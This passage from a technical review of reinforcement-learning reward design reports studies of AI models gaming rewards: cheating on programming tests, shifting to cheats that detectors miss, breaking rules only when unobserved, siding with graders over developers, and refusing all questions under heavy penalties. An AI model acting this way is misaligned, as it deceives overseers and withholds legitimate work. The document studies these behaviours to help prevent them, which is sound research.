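| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

KARL produced more right answers than the fixed penalty with both models, but also more wrong ones. The fixed penalty gave the better score for Qwen. Gao and colleagues prefer a different measure that also penalises excessive abstention, and KARL scores higher on it for both models.

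KARL's reward probably encourages some of those wrong answers. If a model answers a question in groups of eight attempts, and each attempt has a one in twelve chance of being right, about half of the groups will contain a right answer. In those groups, abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, even though each attempt is very unlikely to be right. The method therefore avoids the collapse partly by giving up the threshold that a penalty of 1 is meant to set.

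The mixture of rewards in the first half also mattered. When Gao and colleagues used only the ordinary reward there, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second half had no abstentions to reinforce. Another problem arose when a language model graded each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. The trained model learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as right if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they did not. The researchers fixed this by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" before using the judge to grade correctness.

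### Always answering and reporting confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the highest expected score. If the model is right 70% of the time, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

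Training pushes the model's reported confidence, c, by 2(q − c), where q is the true probability of being right. This push doesn't depend on the model's chance of answering, so it fades only as c approaches q. The designer applies the confidence threshold only after training, and can change it without retraining the model.

The weight α on right answers has to be greater than 1. Without the α term, a model that is right with probability q and reports its confidence accurately has an expected score of 1 − q(1 − q). This is 0.79 for a model that is right 30% of the time and 1 for a model that is always wrong, so the model could raise its score by giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them. With α = 2, the scores become 1.39 and 1, and the model scores higher by being right more often.

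On the same trivia mixture, this training raised the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions and its accuracy was 94%. The confidence came from a small component reading the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. Mohamadi and colleagues tested stated confidence and found that, on maths with a high penalty for errors, it gave fewer right answers than training with abstention.

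### Why some fixed penalties work

Mohamadi and colleagues' successful runs differ from the collapsed ones in several ways, and one may be whether the model was accurate enough to earn points on average by answering everything. Their puzzle model got about 84% right when trained without a penalty. That is above the break-even accuracy for penalties of 1, 2 and 5, and training at those penalties produced selective abstention. It is below the break-even accuracies of 91% and 95% for penalties of 10 and 20, where the model became overcautious for a time or refused everything. This pattern is only suggestive, because 84% is the accuracy after training and the model was probably less accurate at the start.

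Their medical results show that a model does not always learn to refuse everything when answering loses reward on average. The medical model got only half of the questions right, but it still answered about a fifth of them with a penalty of 2. The timing of the decision may also matter. The puzzle model reasoned before choosing whether to answer, while Che and colleagues' models had to choose with their first word. Reasoning first may give a model a stronger signal of whether it is right, and according to the theory, a model can escape the collapse sooner if that signal is unbounded.

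The theory does not cover ordinary transformers, the networks behind most language models. Che and colleagues extended their proof to models that write full answers, but only if answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, and a transformer uses the same parameters for both. Their live tests used ordinary transformers, but all from one model family, with a forced first word and a mixture of questions chosen so that answering would lose points.

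Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested written refusals. They trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, allowed "I don't know" as a final line, and did not divide by the spread. The model was 70% accurate at the start, which gives a break-even penalty of 2.34.

| Penalty | Threshold | Abstained after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
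| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

With a penalty of 9.4, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty of 2.9, answering also lost points at first, but accuracy passed 75% within 40 updates and the model kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race, in which accuracy has to pass the threshold where answering stops losing points before answers become too rare to learn from. With the penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77–80%, and the model stopped answering.

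A designer can train with a lenient reward first, so that the model becomes more accurate before the strict reward applies. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on logic problems where the model could either attempt an answer that a program would check or make an unproved claim for a guaranteed reward. In three runs that used the strict reward from the start, the share of problems the model attempted fell to 4–15% before recovering to 20–47% by the end. In three runs that began with a lenient phase, the share never fell below 67% after the switch to the strict reward and ended at 78–82%.

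## Penalising how a task is done: written rules and cheating detectors

An error penalty depends on the agent's final answer, but an agent can get a good result in a way that nobody would accept, such as phoning a customer who has asked for no more calls. If a program can check each action against a written rule, designers can penalise forbidden actions directly. Cheating is harder to penalise because it takes many forms, so designers have to rely on a detector that sometimes makes mistakes.

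### Rules a program can check

Li and Shi designed their training method, RLVP, for agents that make phone calls and resolve support tickets. Li works at Pine AI, which builds such agents. Rewarding an agent only for resolving disputes can encourage it to call outside business hours or skip an identity check, because doing so may help it resolve more disputes.

RLVP keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a score for individual actions. A program checks every action against the written rules. It penalises actions that break a rule and credits those that meet a requirement, such as reading a file before overwriting it. Training applies each penalty or credit to the action that earned it instead of spreading it over the whole attempt. It also standardises the outcome rewards and the action scores separately, so that neither outweighs the other.

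The action scores provide a training signal even when every attempt fails. If an agent fails in all four attempts to repair a program and deletes a directory in one of them, the penalty still makes the deletion less likely.

Agents trained only on the outcome solved practice tasks in system administration and customer service, but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. RLVP brought violations close to zero and kept success high for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

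Li and Shi then used TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a terminal. They penalised destructive commands, such as one that wipes a database. The table shows averages over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | Outcome reward only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

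The agent did not avoid violations by doing less. The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs, but the model was too weak to show how much the penalties would reduce the performance of an agent that can usually solve the tasks.

On software repair, an 8-billion-parameter model solved almost nothing with either reward. With the outcome reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With RLVP, the number rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Some of that rise is expected because the credits reward such actions directly. But the agent also made fewer untested edits and repeated fewer failed commands, neither of which the credits covered.

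### Four design rules

Li and Shi recommend four rules for penalties of this kind:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure the agent can find the compliant action early in training, and choose a target that is hard to game.

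The inaction trap in the theorem-proving experiment supports the second rule. Adding a credit for progress to the penalty rescued one of three runs, but the other two still collapsed. For the fourth rule, RLVP starts with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, like the one that taught an agent to request access to a protected file. It phases out the penalties and credits once the agent complies.

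The rules also have to suit the task. In a simulation of airline customer service, Li and Shi first tried general rules, such as confirming before making a change. The agent learned to avoid the risky actions altogether, and its reward collapsed. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, prevented the collapse but didn't beat the outcome reward alone. Training on the outcome reward alone raised the average reward from 0.09 to 0.50, while training with one set of policy rules raised it from 0.10 to 0.35. The remaining difficulty was working out which of the permitted changes a customer wanted, which no simple rule could determine.

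A language model can judge behaviour that is hard to capture in written rules, but its mistakes then enter the reward. In another customer service task, Li and Shi replaced the rule-checking program with the agent's own judgement of its actions. The agent caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. Agents trained on these judgements averaged 0.94 violations per attempt and never completed the task. Agents trained with the program averaged 0.38 violations and succeeded 33% of the time. The comparison is weak, though, because the spread of success across the program's three runs is consistent with one run that always succeeded and two that always failed.

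Even an exact rule has to check the right evidence. *Signed RL Environments* (2026), whose default reward is a form of exclusion, scored coding agents on the effects that the operating system recorded, such as which files an agent opened. In some attempts, the agent opened a protected file with a command that didn't name it, so searching the commands for the file's name would have missed the violation.

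### How reliable a detector has to be

Some cheating leaves no such clear record. A coding agent can pass a set of tests without solving the problem, and recognising this requires judgement. During training, a program or model called a detector judges whether an attempt contains the unwanted behaviour.

In the running example, suppose that cheating earns 10, honest work earns 8 and doing nothing earns 0. The designer excludes cheating, but only when the detector catches it, which happens with probability d. Cheating then earns 10(1 − d) on average, and honest work is better when

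10(1 − d) < 8,

which means that d must be above 20%. If the task is so hard that honest work earns only 1 on average, detection has to exceed 90%. In general, if cheating earns A and honest work earns B, honesty pays when

d > 1 − B/A.

A penalty can make up for a poor detection rate. Suppose honest work earns B points and cheating earns 10, minus a penalty of λ if caught. If the detector catches half of all cheats, cheating earns 10 − λ/2 on average, so honest work is better when 10 − λ/2 < B.

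| Honest work earns | Detection rate needed with exclusion | Penalty needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | above 20% | above 4 |
| 4 | above 60% | above 12 |
| 1 | above 90% | above 18 |
| 0 | no rate is enough | above 20 |

False accusations limit how far a designer can raise the penalty. Suppose cheating earns A, honest work earns B, and the detector flags a share d of cheating attempts and a share f of honest ones. As in SafeLife, the penalty has to lie between two limits, which here are (A − B)/(d − f) and B/f. If cheating earns 10, with 50% detection and 10% false accusations, any penalty between 5 and 80 works when honest work earns 8. When honest work earns 1, no penalty works, because it would have to be both above 22.5 and below 10.

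*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives a similar range of penalties for a population of AI systems that humans evaluate and penalise. A penalty that is too high favours systems that only appear compliant or that escape evaluation, because humans sometimes misjudge genuinely compliant systems and penalise them. If the lower limit of the range reaches the upper limit, no penalty favours genuine compliance.

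These calculations assume that every cheat has the same chance of detection. Suppose instead that a detector always catches nine kinds of cheating and never catches a tenth. If all ten are equally common, the detector catches 90% of cheats, but an agent that uses only the tenth kind is never caught. A larger penalty would not deter it, and an adjustable penalty weight would not help, because the weight responds only to violations the detector reports.

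Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, turn this into a general argument about training. They imagine an agent that negotiates deals by email and must never disclose private messages. One policy always obeys this rule, while another breaks it only when doing so helps the deal and nobody would notice. Both policies earn the same reward whenever a violation would be noticed. But if training includes a negotiation that only an unnoticed disclosure can save, the second policy earns more, so training favours it. This preference grows with the reward for closing a deal.

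They claim only that the reward does not favour an agent that always complies, not that every trained agent behaves like this. Where no gain could justify a violation, they recommend making the agent unable to commit it, much as a safety filter does for a robot.

They also suggest relieving the pressure to succeed, which makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. For example, a designer could reward an honest report that a task is impossible. If honest work earns nothing, exclusion cannot make honesty the better choice, however good the detector is. A reward of 3 for such a report lowers the required detection rate to 70%. As with the reward for abstaining, too large a reward could lead the agent to give up on tasks it could do.

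### What a caught cheat should earn

Sometimes a reliable check exists but is impractical to run on every attempt. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to use a limited number of checks in group-relative training. They found that exclusion can be too weak even for cheats that the check catches.

Suppose one attempt in a group of four cheats and earns 10, while the others fail and earn 0. The average is 2.5, so the cheat scores 7.5 above it and training reinforces the cheating. If the designer catches the cheat and sets its reward to 0, all four rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from the group. If the designer sets the reward to −10 instead, the cheat scores 7.5 below the average, and training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have reinforced it. Li and colleagues therefore set the reward for a caught cheat as far below the reward for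 failure as the reward for passing is above it.

They check whole groups of attempts, starting with the groups that have the fewest passes, because training reinforces an uncaught cheat most strongly when few other attempts in its group pass. In a group of 16, a cheat has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, compared with 0.56 if 12 attempts pass.

They tested it on Qwen3-4B, which was already cheating in about a quarter of its attempts at programming problems. Checks were limited to a third of the passing attempts.

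| Which attempts they checked | Attempts that cheated late in training |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | near zero |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Single attempts at random | 46–56% |

All three versions used the same penalty, and each ran three times. The successful version used about half as many checks because the budget for checks was a share of the passes, and passes fell as cheating fell.

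The rewards help explain why random checks failed. An attempt that passed earned 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. If the check catches one cheat in three, cheating still earns 1.5 on average, which is more than an honest failure. Failing honestly earns more only if the check catches over half of cheats.

When Li and colleagues gave attempts caught cheating the same reward as ordinary failures, choosing groups with few passes worked no better than choosing groups at random. These results all depend on the expensive check being reliable.

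### HackTrace: a penalty from the model's internal states

A detector that takes little compute to run can check every attempt. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one that reads a language model's internal states, the numbers the model calculates while it writes. They trained and tested it on 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, with each attempt labelled as cheating or not.

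The labels counted both failed and successful attempts to cheat. A detector trained only on successful cheats can be poor at recognising failed ones. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, such detectors scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at telling attempted cheats from other attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Detectors also trained on failed cheats scored at least 0.96. The best version that needed no extra run of the model scored 0.997 across both kinds of problem.

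Jiang and colleagues then used HackTrace as a training penalty. An attempt's reward was

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the detector's score, from 0 for honest to 1 for cheating. The agent could see the tests but not change them, and its instructions permitted shortcuts. Under neutral instructions, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts, so the experiment shows how well a penalty suppresses cheating and not how common cheating is.

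The table gives results on 60 new problems, averaged over test points from update 20 to update 120. The "mixed" training set included problems whose visible tests were wrong, so only a cheating solution could pass them.

| Training problems | Penalty λ | Passes that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| Mixed | 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
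| Mixed | 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |
| Correct tests only | 0 | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| Correct tests only | 2 | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| Correct tests only | 10 | 4.7% | 28.7% |

The stronger penalties more than tripled honest success. Some honest programs still failed hidden tests, but the share of attempts that were both honest and fully correct also rose, from 5–6% without a penalty to 16–17% with a penalty of 2 or 10.

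The break-even arithmetic fits these results fairly well. A cheat that passes the tests and gets the full detector score earns 1 − λ. At a penalty of 0.5, it earns 0.5, which is more than an honest attempt that passes about 30% of the time earns on average. At a penalty of 1, it earns nothing, so an honest attempt does better whenever it has a chance of passing. Cheating still took time to disappear at that penalty. Almost a third of passes involved cheating in the first 120 updates, but in longer runs the share was 0% between updates 260 and 360. At 0.5, the detector still did worse after longer training than a rival detector that reads the model's internal states while the model answers a question about its own honesty.

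At a penalty of 10, the two detectors performed about equally well, but the rival detector required an extra run of the model. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-14B, and a penalty of 10 reduced cheating from 95.9% of passes to 4.0%.

HackTrace's accuracy may not carry over to other settings. On a different set of programming problems, the version of the detector that did best in the original tests scored only 0.634, while another version scored 0.917.

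### Training against a weak detector

Jiang and colleagues also tried a much simpler detector as the penalty, a classifier based on the words and symbols in the finished code. At first, it separated cheats from honest solutions with a score of 0.96. By update 240, its score on passing attempts by the model it was used to train had fallen to 0.14, far worse than chance, so it usually rated a cheat as more honest than an honest solution. By then, cheating had returned to 46% of passing attempts in training. HackTrace, which played no part in that model's reward, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

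Training can favour cheating that the detector misses, even if the model does not intend to evade detection. Only detected cheating loses reward, so the kinds the detector misses become more common. The mixture of cheats then differs from the one the designers tested the detector on.

Simple detectors do not always fail in this way. Another classifier, based on the code's structure and hardcoded values, held cheating to 1.2% over the same 240 updates. A designer therefore has to measure a detector's accuracy again during training, using labels from a separate source.

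The reward alone does not show whether an agent is cheating. In a small simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 30% of the answers that an imperfect checker accepted at the start of training were wrong. The checker accepted more answers as training continued, but the number of correct answers eventually fell. Reliably checking a larger share of the wrong answers made cheating less common by the end.

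Designers can also discard flagged attempts instead of penalising them. *Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches using detectors of different accuracy. Penalties reduced cheating more at every accuracy level, but with inaccurate detectors they also did more damage to the model's coding ability. With a perfect detector, the trained models coded at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible.

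### Dynalize: writing new penalties during training

Designers can update penalties during training as a model finds new ways to exploit its reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) do this for tasks such as counselling and fiction, where no program can check the answer. The reward for these tasks comes from a preference model, which is trained on human choices between pairs of responses to predict which responses people will like. A language model can raise this reward with habits that do not improve its writing.

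In a method called Dynalize, a second language model reads a sample of 32 responses and their scores every five updates. It looks for undesirable habits that the preference model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. When a habit no longer appears in the sampled responses, Dynalize removes its penalty from the list.

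Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 updates on each task and tested it on benchmarks that were not used to compute the reward.

| Task and training | Preference score late in training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Fiction, preference model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
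| Fiction, Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without the penalties, the preference score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, replies beginning with "Okay" also became more common until the list included a penalty for them.

Dynalize therefore responds only after a habit has become noticeable. The second model must also find evidence of the habit in at least two of the 16 groups it samples, so it is likely to miss rare exploits. The most common habits never disappeared completely. By the end of training, the average counselling reply still matched more than one of the 20 penalties, compared with more than four without Dynalize.

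The benchmark gains are also uneven. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues compared average late-training scores on five aspects of quality. About half of the overall improvement came from one aspect, the quality of communication specific to AI systems, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66. Clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. The penalties may have done more to remove stock phrases than to improve the counselling itself.

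Baldo and colleagues tried to correct their preference model by retraining it on the habits that Dynalize had found. Training on the new version still led to reward hacking, and adding Dynalize still improved the results.

### GRAFT: confining cheating to removable parameters

Dynalize still rewards a model for whatever the penalties miss. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the detector out of the reward. Its method, GRAFT, uses the detector to select which part of the model learns from each attempt.

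GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons. Training updates both sets on attempts that the detector doesn't flag, but only one set on flagged attempts. After training, the designer deletes the set that was updated on flagged attempts, hoping to remove the cheating too. The other set is also trained alone on separate tasks, so that the model still works after the deletion.

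In the running example, a large penalty makes a detectable cheat worth less than honest work but leaves an undetectable cheat worth 10. Training then favours replacing detectable cheats with undetectable ones. GRAFT leaves both worth 10, so the model gains nothing by switching.

Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of cheating. Their detector always flagged one kind and never flagged the other two. Without intervention, the model cheated in most attempts. With a reward penalty, it stopped using the flagged kind but cheated in another way in about 26% of attempts. A designer who trusted the detector would have concluded that the model was honest. The result was similar for every penalty size the researchers tried.

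During training with GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, all three kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, which matched the best of the other methods. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt adjust both sets, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the deletion, so directing the updates was necessary.

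They repeated the comparison with a 135-million-parameter model on six simpler tasks. Models trained by penalising or discarding flagged attempts again cheated almost only in ways the detector missed. GRAFT gave the lowest overall rate of cheating, although in these tests it also used a penalty for a small part of training.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on about 30%. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an instruction is not always desirable. Without the instruction, the cheating rate was below about 5% for most methods, so GRAFT had little room to do better.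 Each method had only one training run.

GRAFT often performed worse on the task than training with a reward penalty, possibly because deleting neurons also removed something useful the model had learned. If the model cheats in every attempt during training, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. If what it learns from detected cheats has little in common with what it learns from undetected ones, deletion may not remove the undetected cheating.

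Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties lead to undetected cheating, and did not measure how often this happens in practice. Their detectors were simple programs with clear blind spots, whereas a commercial developer would probably use a language model. Ward and colleagues suggest that designers with several detectors could use some for penalties and others for GRAFT.

### Deterring cheating with a notice

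Designers can also try to reduce cheating after training. *Truthgate* (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, so every pass was evidence of cheating. Stronger models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. The models admitted every cheat when asked but almost never mentioned one otherwise.

The researchers then tested four versions of a one-sentence notice in the instructions for one of the models, Claude Sonnet. Each version cut its cheating by 64–95%, with no measurable loss of honest passes. They also offered the model a channel that they described as unrecorded, and the remaining cheating did not move there. An agent that cheated only where nobody would notice, like the one Baum and colleagues describe, would probably have used that channel. But the result covers only one model and one kind of task.

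## Whether the avoided behaviour stays avoided

Most of the earlier experiments tested agents soon after training, on tasks much like those they had practised. Designers often later train an agent for longer, replace it with a larger one or give it unfamiliar work. An agent that used to follow a rule can then start breaking it, even if the success criterion stays the same.

### Larger agents under the same flawed reward

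*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations. The agents controlled cars in traffic, set a city's COVID restrictions, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained each agent on a flawed reward, then scored it on the true reward, which measured what they wanted. They made agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

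| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too low | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too low | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weight on health too low | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
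| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too low | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Four of the flaws were weights set too low, like the crash penalties in driving. Only one of these four lowered the true reward as the networks grew. But longer training could still lower it. When an agent trained on the Riverraid reward with too little weight on smooth movement, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

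The clearest sudden change came when the reward used average speed instead of commuting time. Cars controlled by the agent had to join a busy highway from a side road. With small networks, the cars merged and slightly slowed the other traffic. Above a certain network size, the agent stopped the cars on the side road and they never merged.

Suppose 19 cars travel along the highway at 20 metres per second while one waits to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 18, the average speed is 18. If it keeps waiting, the average is (19 × 20 + 0)/20 = 19, so the flawed reward is higher, but the average commute is longer. Over a kilometre, merging gives every car a trip of about 56 seconds. If the car waits instead, the other 19 take 50 seconds each. Even if the waiting car completes the kilometre in ten minutes, the average trip is (19 × 50 + 600)/20 = 77.5 seconds.

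In this case, attempts with a higher flawed reward tended to have a lower true reward. In most of the other cases, the two rewards were positively correlated, even where training on the flawed reward eventually lowered the true one. A designer who checked only the correlation in those cases would have seen little reason to worry.

In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave the patient more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 per unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks used more extra insulin than this for each visit they prevented, so their treatment was more expensive overall. Whether that is a failure depends on the patient, since someone who can easily afford insulin might prefer the lower risk.

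Greater capability sometimes helped. Under the Riverraid reward that penalised shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the game, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start. The networks were small by current standards and the researchers chose the flaws in the rewards, so the five failures in nine cases do not show how often a real reward will fail.

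### Why more skill can cause a sudden change

A break-even penalty is a threshold in the success criterion. In the traffic simulation, the agent crossed a threshold because it had become more capable, while the criterion stayed the same.

The penalty needed to deter an exploit depends on how often the exploit works. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 8, while an exploit earns 14 if it works and nothing if it fails. The designer subtracts 3 whenever the agent tries the exploit. If it works with probability s, trying it earns 14s − 3 on average, which is more than 8 once s exceeds 11/14, or about 79%.

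| Chance that the exploit works | Return from trying it | Best choice | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | Honest work | None |
| 70% | 6.8 | Honest work | Above 1.8 |
| 80% | 8.2 | Exploit | Above 3.2 |
| 100% | 11 | Exploit | Above 6 |

The agent's best choice changes abruptly even though its skill rises smoothly. A designer who tested a penalty of 3 on the agent with 70% skill would see no exploits and might conclude that the penalty was large enough, but the same penalty would fail on a better agent. Basing the penalty on the most that the exploit could ever earn avoids this problem. Exclusion also avoids it, as long as the detector always catches the exploit.

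Pan and colleagues warned that extrapolating from weaker agents could miss these changes. As a safeguard, they measured how differently each new policy and a smaller, trusted one would act in the same situations. They scored each method of comparison by how often a harmful policy differed more from the trusted one than an acceptable policy did, with 50% as chance. One method scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck but 45% on COVID restrictions. Another scored 88% on COVID but 57% on one of the merging tasks. Every method they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, so none reliably detected harmful policies.

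Behaviour can also change abruptly while a single agent trains. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. In a grid world, regret fell in sharp steps, and a measure of the policy's complexity rose at the same points. A policy that has stopped changing may therefore be between steps, so there is reason to keep testing for exploits even when the reward curve is flat.

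### What makes a trait spread

An exploit also has to occur often enough for training to reinforce it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait, such as a writing habit or a tendency to cheat, more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines.

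A simple case shows two of the quantities that matter. Suppose a policy shows a trait in a share p of its attempts, and these earn g more than the others on average. If a single adjustable number determines whether the trait appears, as in the earlier model of refusals, training pushes that number by

p(1 − p) × g.

With an advantage of 2 points, the push is 0.5 when the trait appears in half of attempts but 0.02 when it appears in 1%. A rare trait can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

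A penalty above break-even makes the trait decline, but this push also weakens as the trait becomes rare. With a penalty of 5, the trait's advantage is −3, so the push is −0.75 at a rate of 50% and −0.003 at a rate of 0.1%. Because training doesn't quite remove the trait, it can reinforce the remaining attempts and make the trait common again if the designer later drops the penalty or the agent finds a version of the trait that earns more reward.

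Penalties may also cover only part of the training. Suppose the trait gains 2 points in each of ten environments, and the designer can detect it in only three, where it costs 5. Its average advantage across all ten is

(7 × 2 − 3 × 3)/10 = 0.5,

so a policy that treats every environment alike will keep the trait. If the designer could detect it in five environments, the average would be −0.5 and the policy would drop the trait everywhere, including where nobody could see it. A policy that can tell the environments apart does better still by dropping the trait only where it costs something.

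The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An agent that works out what earns reward can use the same approach everywhere, whereas a habit learned for one kind of task may be useless in another.

Suppose training lasts 12 rounds, split equally among the environments. Each environment has its own useful habit, and a general strategy works in all of them but starts out a thousand times less common than any habit. Each round doubles the odds of whichever behaviour earned the reward.

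| Environments | Rounds of practice for each habit | Rounds for the general strategy | General strategy relative to each habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 2.05 |

For the same total amount of training, the general strategy never catches up with the habits when there is one environment, but narrowly overtakes them when there are six. The calculation assumes that practice in one environment carries over fully to the rest, which may not be true in real training. *Physics of RL*, an earlier piece on the same question, reached a similar result with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before reward-seeking dominated.

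Designers often add more kinds of tasks so that an agent will not learn a shortcut that works on only a few of them. This variety should weaken narrow shortcuts, but it may strengthen the one that works on the most tasks.

### Models that follow their grader

A penalty can teach a model to avoid a behaviour, or to avoid whatever it predicts its grader (the automated process that scores its work) will penalise. The model acts the same way in both cases as long as the grader penalises the behaviour.

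Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy imply that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the developer wants the opposite. Those for the other copy reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same task, and the researchers calculate

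grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it − rate when the developer wants it.

The gap is zero if a model ignores both parties, and a positive gap means that it sides with the grader. The researchers instil these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. They need two copies because documents about a behaviour could make it more common just by mentioning it.

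In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete its programming task. The researchers ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of the same training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
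|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A designer who tested only the late version that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found a fairly honest model. The documents also affected honesty in other ways. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the model did before it was given the documents, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

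Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during o3's training, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

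A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), tests the method on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit its rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly showed a much smaller change.

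The o3 results come from one training run, and the tested versions are not the one OpenAI released. An attempt in December 2026 to reproduce the trend in Olmo 3, an open model family, failed. The trend may therefore depend on how a developer trains its model, and reinforcement learning may not always produce it.

Where reward-seeking does occur, it weakens the case for relying on penalties. The companion post argues that training against a misbehaviour may change only what the model believes its grader rewards. Such a model would stop misbehaving where it expects a penalty, and its behaviour elsewhere would depend on its guesses about who is grading and how. Those guesses can be wrong. OpenAI describes how a model can recognise an alignment test but conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one.

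### Reward hacking that spreads to other misbehaviour

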